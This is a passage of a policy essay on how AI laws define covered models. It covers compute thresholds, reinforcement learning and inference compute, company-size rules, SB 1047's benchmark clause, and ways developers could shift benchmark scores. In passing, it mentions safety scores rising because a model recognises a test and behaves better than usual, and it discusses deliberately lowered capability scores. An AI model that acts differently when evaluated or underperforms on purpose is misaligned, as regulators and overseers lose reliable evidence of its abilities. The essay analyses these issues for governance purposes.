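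Their calculation treats extra training as more of the same pre-training. Reinforcement learning has much larger effects for the same compute. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which scored 77% on the GPQA Diamond science test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Epoch AI thinks that o1's extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed almost nothing. These are estimates, since OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Part of the gain also came from letting o1 reason for longer.

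DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because DeepSeek tested the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 10% to 71%, and the reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

So the training behind o1 would probably fall below the 15% cut-off, and R1-Zero's would fall below one third. If an independent company had done R1-Zero's reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's base model, the EU's indicative test would have suggested no significant change, even though the model's mathematics score had risen sevenfold. The Commission could still find that the capabilities had changed, but the company would have had little reason to come forward. Tests based on compute also miss modifications that use even less of it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists fine-tuning that removes safeguards among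 the low-compute modifications that can raise risk, and adds that a company could stop its training just short of any compute limit.

Compute for reinforcement learning was also growing fast. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of a leading model's total. In July that year, xAI described the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4 as on the scale of pre-training. This pace can't last once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute budget, because it can then grow only as fast as the budget does. Leading developers have published little that would let outsiders separate reinforcement learning compute from pre-training compute for 2026 models. Anthropic's December statement about its 2026 models, for example, doesn't give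 reinforcement learning's share of the total.

The EU and California both count reinforcement learning toward their compute thresholds, so its growth has two opposing effects. Total compute becomes a worse guide to a model's ability, because models with the same total can now differ more depending on how the developer divided it. But when developers add reinforcement learning to the pre-training they already do, totals rise and more models exceed the thresholds.

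### Computation at the time of use

Training compute totals exclude inference compute, the computation used each time somebody runs a model. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or a program can have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. At about 2 operations per parameter per token, a model with 30 billion active parameters uses 6 × 10^13 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it writes a million tokens to reach a better answer, it uses 6 × 10^16 operations, but its training compute doesn't change.

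Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount of inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks. These estimates are rough because they date from early 2025 and rest on experiments that were not designed to measure this tradeoff.

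A company with a popular product would have little reason to use this exchange to stay under a threshold. Suppose it trains the 30-billion-parameter model with 10^24 FLOP instead of a larger one with 10^26, and compensates by spending 1,000 times as much compute on each answer. After about 1.7 billion answers, the extra inference has used up all the compute saved on training. For someone who needs only a few answers, the cost is small. A million tokens from this model take about three minutes on a single A100 chip at its rated speed, though chips run well below that speed when they generate text. The more likely danger is therefore that a model falls below the threshold for ordinary commercial reasons and a determined user then gets much more out of it than regulators would expect from its training compute.

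Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, treats compute spent on inference as a reason to doubt thresholds altogether. It argues that the bill was out of date before it could become law, because its stated purpose was to regulate the next generation of frontier models but it probably wouldn't have covered the first o1 models.

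Epoch AI accepts much of this criticism but still sees a use for thresholds. Reasoning training works well only on a strong base model, and the most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing first in the models with the most compute. If every model can use more compute to answer a question, those with more training should stay ahead.

That reply works if the aim is to find the most capable models of the day. It works less well for finding every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, because a model can be far behind the leaders and still be able to do it. The benefit of longer computation also depends on the task. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as with a mathematical answer, a program that either runs or doesn't, or a break-in to a computer system. Success is usually harder to check in a long laboratory procedure, since each attempt takes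 days of physical work. I therefore expect inference compute to weaken thresholds more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

Adding inference to the training count wouldn't solve the problem. The 30-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 170 billion ordinary answers, so the total would mostly measure how much it was used. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend taking inference into account when setting the threshold instead. But if the EU lowered its threshold by a factor of 100, the saving they estimate, it would fall to 10^23 FLOP. The Commission already uses that figure to decide whether a model is general-purpose, so nearly every general-purpose model would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

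## Proposals to redraw the line: lower thresholds, moving thresholds and rules for companies

A training compute threshold low enough to cover models that gain capability through distillation, inference compute or better algorithms would also cover many harmless models and small developers. Most proposals therefore add a second condition to the threshold or replace compute as the measure.

### A lower line for large developers

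In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a compute threshold one-tenth of California's that would apply only to large developers. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), written mainly for the US federal government, would place duties on developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, because dangerous models may come to need less compute.

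A large developer would have to publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders, and on any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Developers would then gain much less by keeping a single model under the threshold. The distilled student in the earlier example, trained with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would not need its own documentation at release, but the company would still have to cover it in the risk report.

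The lower threshold would also make counting disputes less important for the largest models. A developer whose true total is 1.1 × 10^26 might get under California's threshold by leaving out some of its reinforcement learning. It would have to leave out more than nine-tenths of the total to get under 10^25. But at the pace estimated earlier, algorithmic progress would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in only about two and a half years.

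On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected that a 10^25 threshold would burden small developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

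The compute threshold alone supports Sacks, since many start-ups can afford the roughly $7 million of hardware needed for a 10^25 FLOP training run. Epoch AI lists two start-up models trained with almost exactly that much compute, Inflection-2 and Mistral Large. But the size limit exempts most such companies. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no duties under Anthropic's proposal even if it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, and neither would an independent developer. EconoTimes' account of Sacks's remarks doesn't mention the limit.

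The spending limit gives less protection to start-ups with rich investors. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED that he found it hard to imagine a start-up meeting the threshold. WIRED thinks a handful could, because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital. A start-up with almost no revenue could meet the threshold and then have to pay for testing and reports with its investors' money. Still, most people would not call a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research a small firm. In October, Sacks himself acknowledged that some ideas in a draft bill from Anthropic could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St., so the dispute narrows to which companies qualify.

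His figure of 10^27 is also a questionable guide to where the line should be. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26, so a line much closer to 10^27 would not cover them.

Both sides have commercial interests. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* describes Sacks as a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies. Investors in start-ups benefit when start-ups avoid compliance costs. Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which Fortune (2026) explains as using fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. A size limit would be an odd way to do that, because it exempts the smallest competitors and covers Anthropic.

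Anthropic probably has more to gain from other parts of its legislative plans. Its draft bill, which leaked in October, would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks the draft puts the company's business interests ahead of safety, partly because only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

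Companies could game the size limit in new ways. California counts a company's gross revenue, but Anthropic's proposal counts only revenue "derived" from AI. A company that uses its own model to choose advertisements could record the proceeds as advertising income. The spending test would cover many companies of that size, but they could try to classify research as product development or general infrastructure.

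### A line that follows the largest training run

Training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning in April 2025, forecasts how many more and compares fixed thresholds with one that moves.

They began with the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of another researcher's forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The largest model would take between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. To divide that compute among models of different sizes, they used a regularity in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023:

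share of compute used by models of size m or smaller ≈ (m / M)^k

Here m and M are amounts of training compute, M is the amount used for the year's largest model, and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest use 10% of the compute and the rest use 90%. Kumar and Manning then ran a simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. Each run drew models at random from each size range until they had used up that range's compute. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

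| Year | Total above 10^25 at year's end | Total above 10^26 at year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column shows the count under a relative threshold, which stays almost level as the industry grows because total compute cancels out. If k is 1, the formula implies that the number of models between M/10 and M is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, divided by the largest model's share of the year's training compute. A share of 16%, near the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, gives about 14 models. If one run took half of all training compute, only about five models would be that close to it.

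Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. The test is weak because they had used data from the same years to build the method. Their data source also lists only notable models, so the true numbers are probably higher, especially for models far smaller than the largest. However, some models in the forecast would fall under neither European nor American law, because their developers sell only in other countries.

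No complete public count for December 2026 seems to exist. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25. That count fits the forecast's path from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but couldn't rule out. It has separately projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24.

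Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the real number above 10^26 may be lower. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI often infers a language model's compute from its test scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, because better training methods produce the same scores with less computation.

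A relative threshold would give a regulator a steady workload and make it harder for developers to plan to stay just below the line. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator resets the threshold every three months, so a developer planning a longer project wouldn't know exactly how much compute it could use while keeping the finished model exempt.

The drawback is that dangerous models can become exempt as the largest training runs grow. Suppose the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the law covers new models above a tenth of that. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, after two years it uses 8 × 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is 8 × 10^26. A new model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have tied the record two years earlier, is now exempt. It is also much more capable than the old record holder, because two years of better algorithms have had the same effect as using about six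 times as much compute.

Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the leaders. A model that can help someone make a known pathogen is just as dangerous when better models exist. Unfamiliar dangers are more likely to appear first in the leading models, so a relative threshold makes more sense for duties such as searching for new risks. A fixed threshold could still trigger tests for known risks.

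A relative line would also let one company's training run change the legal status of other companies' models. Before February 2025, the largest run with an estimate on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI then released Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That release would have raised a line set at one tenth of the record from about 5 × 10^24 to about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, exempting new models trained with as much compute as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B.

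The company with the largest model might gain by overstating that model's compute. The model is covered anyway, and a higher total raises the threshold for the company's smaller models. Three models on Epoch AI's list, including Claude Sonnet 4, are between 5.0 and 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest model's total had been 15% higher, the threshold would have been about 5.3 × 10^25 and would have excluded new models of that size. The EU accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and rivals would struggle to check the company's figure.

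### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI, whichever models they train. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration.

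A company rule would make most of the methods in the earlier sections pointless. A company could distil a small student, use more compute for inference or leave abandoned runs out of its count, and its legal status would stay the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan add a case that is hard for any compute rule. A company uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design and stays below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the first model's computation counts towards the second's total, a question that a company rule avoids.

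Under rules for companies, officials also wouldn't have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. They could require a company to regularly disclose any major new capability it finds in any of its models. The duties could also cover dangers that don't come from a single model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or the combined effect of hundreds of small models working together.

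Anthropic's proposal would work in much the same way, even though it includes a compute threshold. The hardware for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs less than 1% of a $1 billion research budget. Almost any company that meets the spending test by developing general-purpose models would train one above the threshold, so coverage would usually depend on the company's size.

The obvious way to game a company rule is to split the company. If three subsidiaries spend $400 million each, none reaches $1 billion, although the group spends $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this problem. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a sham company and hold its owners responsible, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related firms. Labour law can treat closely connected firms as one employer, and banking regulators look at which firms are under common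 control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that evasion would be easy to see because so few companies work at the frontier.

An affiliates clause is simpler because it adds the group's figures together from the start, so nobody has to prove a sham. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text doesn't include one, but the state laws in California, New York and Illinois count affiliates' revenue. So does a House discussion draft with tiers at $50 million and $500 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

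Such clauses usually depend on ownership or control. Suppose a technology company spends $900 million on its own AI research. An independent laboratory also has a budget of $900 million, and the company supplies most of it, in chips and money, in return for a minority stake. The two may not count as affiliates, in which case neither passes $1 billion. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by counting partners' contributions as part of a developer's own spending, but that still wouldn't combine the two budgets.

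The choice between revenue and spending affects when the duties start. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue grows from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 becomes "large" only in 2028. Research spending usually comes before a model's release, so a test based on it could apply sooner. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, "plans to spend", would start the duties even earlier, but officials would need evidence of a company's plans.

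None of this would cover a small firm with a dangerous model. Suppose a company with 30 employees spends $20 million in a year on further training an openly available model in virology. Its spending would be 2% of Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, however much the finished model could help someone make a weapon. A compute rule might cover the model if the rule also counted the compute used to train the original model.

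Ball and Ramakrishnan take this problem more seriously than the splitting of companies. They suggest that if only a manageable number of firms could build such models, a separate set of company rules might cover those firms. If the ability spread widely, governments might consider restricting who may possess or use powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure in any case, and admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

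Under a hybrid approach, a single model above 10^26 FLOP would trigger duties covering everything its developer does. This would close the gap in SB 53 that leaves out a large developer's smaller models. But a company could still avoid all the duties by keeping every model below that threshold, and it would gain more by doing so than it does now.

### Anti-avoidance clauses and case-by-case decisions

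Many countries' tax laws contain a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. An AI law could similarly let a regulator disregard any step a developer took mainly to stay below a threshold. None of the AI laws discussed so far appears to have such a clause.

The clause would work best against companies that change how their computation is counted without changing the model. For example, if a developer published its synthetic data only to use the EU's exemption for public data, officials could count the computation as if the data were still private. If it split a training run between two friendly firms, officials could add the parts together. The clause would be less useful against a developer that stopped training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, because it would have used less computation and officials would have nothing to add back.

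They would also have to prove the developer's purpose, and companies would soon learn to record a commercial reason in their planning documents. Such a clause would probably deter crude schemes that make no business sense, but it would do nothing about ordinary gains in efficiency.

A regulator that can designate individual models below the threshold, as in the EU, doesn't have to establish whether a developer stayed below it on purpose. But this power reduces legal certainty, because a developer can't be sure before training whether a model will bring extra duties.

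California's SB 53 includes a preference for certainty. When the California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can apply a definition before they train or release a model, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the purposes of SB 53, so if Congress set a threshold of 10^25, that could influence California's.

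Naming models case by case gives developers little certainty in advance, but outsiders can check the decisions fairly well because anyone with access to a released model can test it. Developers can plan around a compute threshold, but outsiders often have to guess a model's total compute. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for companies that publish audited accounts, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is.

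Discretion also lets officials favour some companies over others. Hashim thinks Anthropic drafted its bill to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested limits on any official power to restrict models, including equal standards for equally capable models and quick access to the courts. A power to name models would need similar limits. Even with them, companies would have reason to lobby the officials who decide and to draw less attention to what their models can do.

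The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, proposes a compromise between a fixed threshold and case-by-case decisions. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to define frontier AI by dangerous capabilities and to update the definition regularly in consultation with industry. The Center for Data Innovation argues that current compute thresholds impose a "compliance tax" on harmless models, and it wants a federal definition because the state and EU definitions may diverge further.

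A published rule would give developers more certainty between updates than case-by-case naming. They could also use the consultation to argue for a definition that excluded their own models. Once the rule was in place, their attention would shift from compute totals to test results, many of which they produce themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger based on dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to investigate those properties or disclose what they find.

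## SB 1047's early benchmark clause and the problem of writing test scores into law

The Center for Data Innovation's idea of defining frontier AI by what models can do has a precedent in California. In the spring of 2024, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with less compute, if they used enough that they "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained above that threshold in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 16 April, measured performance by the benchmarks "commonly used" to assess the overall performance of leading general-purpose models.

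The clause was meant to keep powerful models covered as training became more efficient, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April. The words "in 2024" fixed the standard of comparison, so the compute needed to meet that standard would fall every year. At the pace of algorithmic progress estimated earlier, a model trained with about 10^25 operations would meet it by the end of 2026. The clause would then probably have covered many of the Claude models that Anthropic says it trained with less than 10^26.

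But nobody had yet built the model that developers were supposed to compare theirs with. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first known model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. Until then, a developer would have had to estimate such a model's score by extrapolating from smaller models. Wiener acknowledged that performance on any single task rises with compute less predictably than average performance does.

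The committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as "commonly used", and Wiener promised to clarify the definition. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the definition gave developers "little to no certainty" and would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that small models can be more dangerous than large ones, an objection that applies equally to compute thresholds and benchmarks. Other critics feared that the clause would eventually cover smaller models of similar general ability, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The clause was meant to cover such models, so these critics were objecting to the policy more than to its wording.

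Wiener removed the benchmark clause on 5 June 2024. The amended bill covered only models that had used more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill, designed to get stronger over time, would now get weaker because $100 million buys more computation each year. He cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations already cost as little as $70 million. At that price, a model could use 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill covered it. The final text let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, so officials would have done the updating that the benchmark clause was supposed to do automatically.

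The April text also used benchmarks to exempt models. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" by comparing its model with one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or was already exempt. The developer's model qualified if it would score lower than the other on all the relevant benchmarks and was no more capable in general. The developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury. A developer that made a good-faith mistake could still comply if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The June amendments replaced the benchmark comparison with a comparison of general capability.

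### Score cut-offs in other proposals

The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, went further in April 2024 with *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a new federal agency would initially have classed a model as "medium-concern" if its final training run used at least 10^24 FLOP. The developer would have had to test the model every month during training. If it scored 80% on any one of a list of benchmarks, it would have become "high-concern", and the developer would have had to report the result, stop training, and get a permit before continuing.

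Monthly tests would have produced scores during training instead of after it. The word "any" also makes it harder for a developer to benefit from chance. Suppose a model would get 77% of questions right in the long run on each of five 500-question benchmarks. The chance that at least one score is 80% or more is roughly one in four, so a developer just below the cut-off would often cross it by bad luck.

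No bill from 2025 or 2026 seems to use a fixed score to decide which models it covers. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) copies SB 1047's final combination of compute and cost. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) again starts at 10^26 operations and adds revenue and spending thresholds. An official could raise those thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even though the official must take more efficient algorithms into account. Benchmarks appear only at a later stage, when organisations seeking a licence to assess the largest developers must explain which tests they would use. They can lose the licence if technical progress makes their methods obsolete.

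The closest thing to a score trigger in 2026 is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave three federal agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the order also provides for a government review before release, but participation is voluntary. The EU, by contrast, lists benchmark results among its criteria for designating a model but doesn't name a test or a score.

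### When developers want low scores and when they want high ones

The Center for AI Policy's draft could have led a developer to want the same model to score low on some tests and high on others. During training, it would want the model to stay under 80% on the capability tests. When it later applied for a permit to release the model, it would want high scores on whatever tests the agency accepted as evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended.

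Commercial interests partly counteract the incentive to score low. Companies advertise high scores in mathematics and programming, so one that reported 65% to a regulator and 85% to customers would be easy to catch. By contrast, a company can report a low compute total without losing sales. The commercial incentive to score high is weaker on tests of dangerous skills, such as planning work with a pathogen, because few customers choose a model for those skills. Commercial interests do not discourage companies from inflating safety scores, since both regulators and customers reward high ones.

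The Center for AI Policy's draft made it a misdemeanor to intentionally sabotage a benchmark score to get less scrutiny, punishable by fines and six months to a year in jail. Mowshowitz thinks it should be a felony because it amounts to lying on an application. Either way, prosecutors would have to prove intent, and many choices that lower a score have an innocent explanation.

### How much a reporting choice can change the result

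Suppose a law imposes duties on models that score at least 70% on a test of 500 questions, and a model would get exactly 70% right in the long run. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool and the model's answers are independent of one another, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical size of the chance variation, is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points

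Now suppose the developer runs the test five times, each time with a fresh random set of 500 questions, and reports the lowest score. The lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard errors below the mean, so the expected score falls by about 2.4 points, to 67.6%. If the developer wants to pass a safety test, it can report the highest of the five and raise its expected score by the same amount.

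| Model's true rate | Result the developer wants | Chance with one test | Chance when it picks from five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | Below 70%, to avoid duties | About 15% | About 55% |
| 68% | 70% or more, to get permission | About 18% | About 63% |

Repeating the same 500 questions usually gives the developer less room to lower the score. If the model always answers 60% of them correctly, always fails 20%, and gets the other 20% right half the time, its average is still 70%. But only the last group varies between runs, so the standard error is 1 point, and choosing the lowest of five runs lowers the score by about 1.2 points.

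A law could deal with this fairly easily. It could require the average score over a number of runs set in advance, or a test with 2,000 questions, which would halve the standard error. It could also require a margin, so that a model counted as below 70% only if it scored under about 66%.

How a developer sets up a test can matter much more. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The same model was tested on machines with different amounts of memory and processing power. Its score varied by 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-equipped set-ups, either of which a developer could defend as normal.

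A bigger gap appeared in results for OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. The public version scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI may have given the model more computation per question or better supporting software, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced. The 15-point gap is about six times the shift from choosing among five samples, and it could have arisen without any misreporting.

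Developers can also choose which version to submit. In April 2025, Meta took second place on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between anonymous answers, with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. The version Meta released to the public later ranked about 30 places lower. Singh, Hooker and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release.

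OpenAI and Meta both had commercial reasons to want high scores, and no legal duty depended on the results. These cases show how far a score can move, but they aren't evidence that anyone has lowered one to avoid regulation. A developer that wanted to do so could reverse the same choices by submitting a weaker version, withholding tools or limiting how long the model may reason.

A regulator could set the tools, the number of attempts and the computation allowed for each question, though it would have to revise these conditions as people found better ways to use models. It could also base duties on the highest score a company had recorded anywhere, including in its advertising. That would stop companies from choosing their lowest result, but it would discourage them from looking for high scores on tests of dangerous skills.

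### Saturated tests and leaked questions

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. By September 2026, models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who had been more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of 2026. A legislator who wrote a 50% cut-off into a bill in early 2025 would probably have expected it to apply only to models several years away.

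A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Whether saturation ruins a legal cut-off depends on the law's purpose. If a score of 50% showed that a model could help someone make a weapon, a law should cover every model above 50%, however many there were. But if the law is meant to pick out the few most capable models, a saturated test is useless, because many models score near the top and small differences between them may come from errors in the questions.

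Such errors can be common. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers widely used to compare models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least 59% of them, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%. Under a rule like the Center for AI Policy's, with a cut-off of 80%, that model would exceed the threshold by only about four percentage points.

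OpenAI also found that leading models, including its own and competitors', could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some of the problems, which means they had seen them in training. The problems come from public software projects, so a developer can train on them without intending to cheat. A leaked question raises a model's score without making the model more capable. This helps a developer that needs a high safety score but hurts one that wants to stay below a capability cut-off. The second developer has a good reason to remove test questions from its training data, which is sound practice anyway. If its model scored high, it could also argue that leaked questions had inflated the result, and a regulator without access to the training data would struggle to disprove this.

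### Combined indices and secret questions

A common reply is that a law shouldn't depend on a single test. An index that averages ten benchmarks of 500 questions each has a standard error of about 0.65 points, compared with 2 for a single benchmark, if the errors are independent. Manipulating one benchmark score by 10 points moves the average by only 1. Officials can also add harder tests as the old ones saturate, although someone must then decide how to make new index scores comparable with earlier ones.

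Averaging benchmark scores into an index does not correct for choices that affect every test. If a developer withholds tools and each score falls by 8 points, the index also falls by 8 points. An average can also hide a dangerous speciality. A model with expert-level virology and mediocre results elsewhere might stay well below a general cut-off, whereas the Center for AI Policy's "any benchmark" rule would cover it if virology was on the list. An index of safety benchmarks would not necessarily measure safety either, because some of those scores rise with general ability.

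Secret questions are a better answer to leaks, provided they stay secret. Epoch AI never published most of the FrontierMath problems, but in January 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set held back for checking. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and there is no public evidence that it broke the agreement. Still, a regulator using the benchmark would have had to rely on a promise from one of the companies it was testing. Secrecy also doesn't prevent saturation, since FrontierMath scores still rose to 94%.

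Secret questions do very little to stop a developer that wants a low score. Without having seen the questions, a company can submit a version with less training in biology or limit how long the model reasons. To prevent that, a regulator that wrote its own secret test would also have to choose which version of the model to test and how much help to give it.

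## Safety benchmarks that can improve without safer models

When a law requires developers to prove that a model is safe, they want it to score well on safety benchmarks. Scores can rise for reasons that don't necessarily make the model less dangerous. The model may have become more capable in general, its training material may have resembled the test, or it may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. The developer may also have published the best of many results.

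### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on common safety benchmarks follow general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

They began by giving each model a single capability score. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most:

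capability score of model i = Σ_j w_j × z_ij

Here z_ij is model i's rescaled result on benchmark j, and w_j is that benchmark's weight. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. This single score accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that makes a chatbot, it accounted for 78%.

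For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the chat models by safety and by capability and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks. ρ is 1 when the two rankings are in the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they have no relationship. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, ρ is 0.8. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison with training compute for the 21 chat models with compute estimates. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer result.

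| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | The same, by public vote | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
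| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get past refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 | −0.67 |
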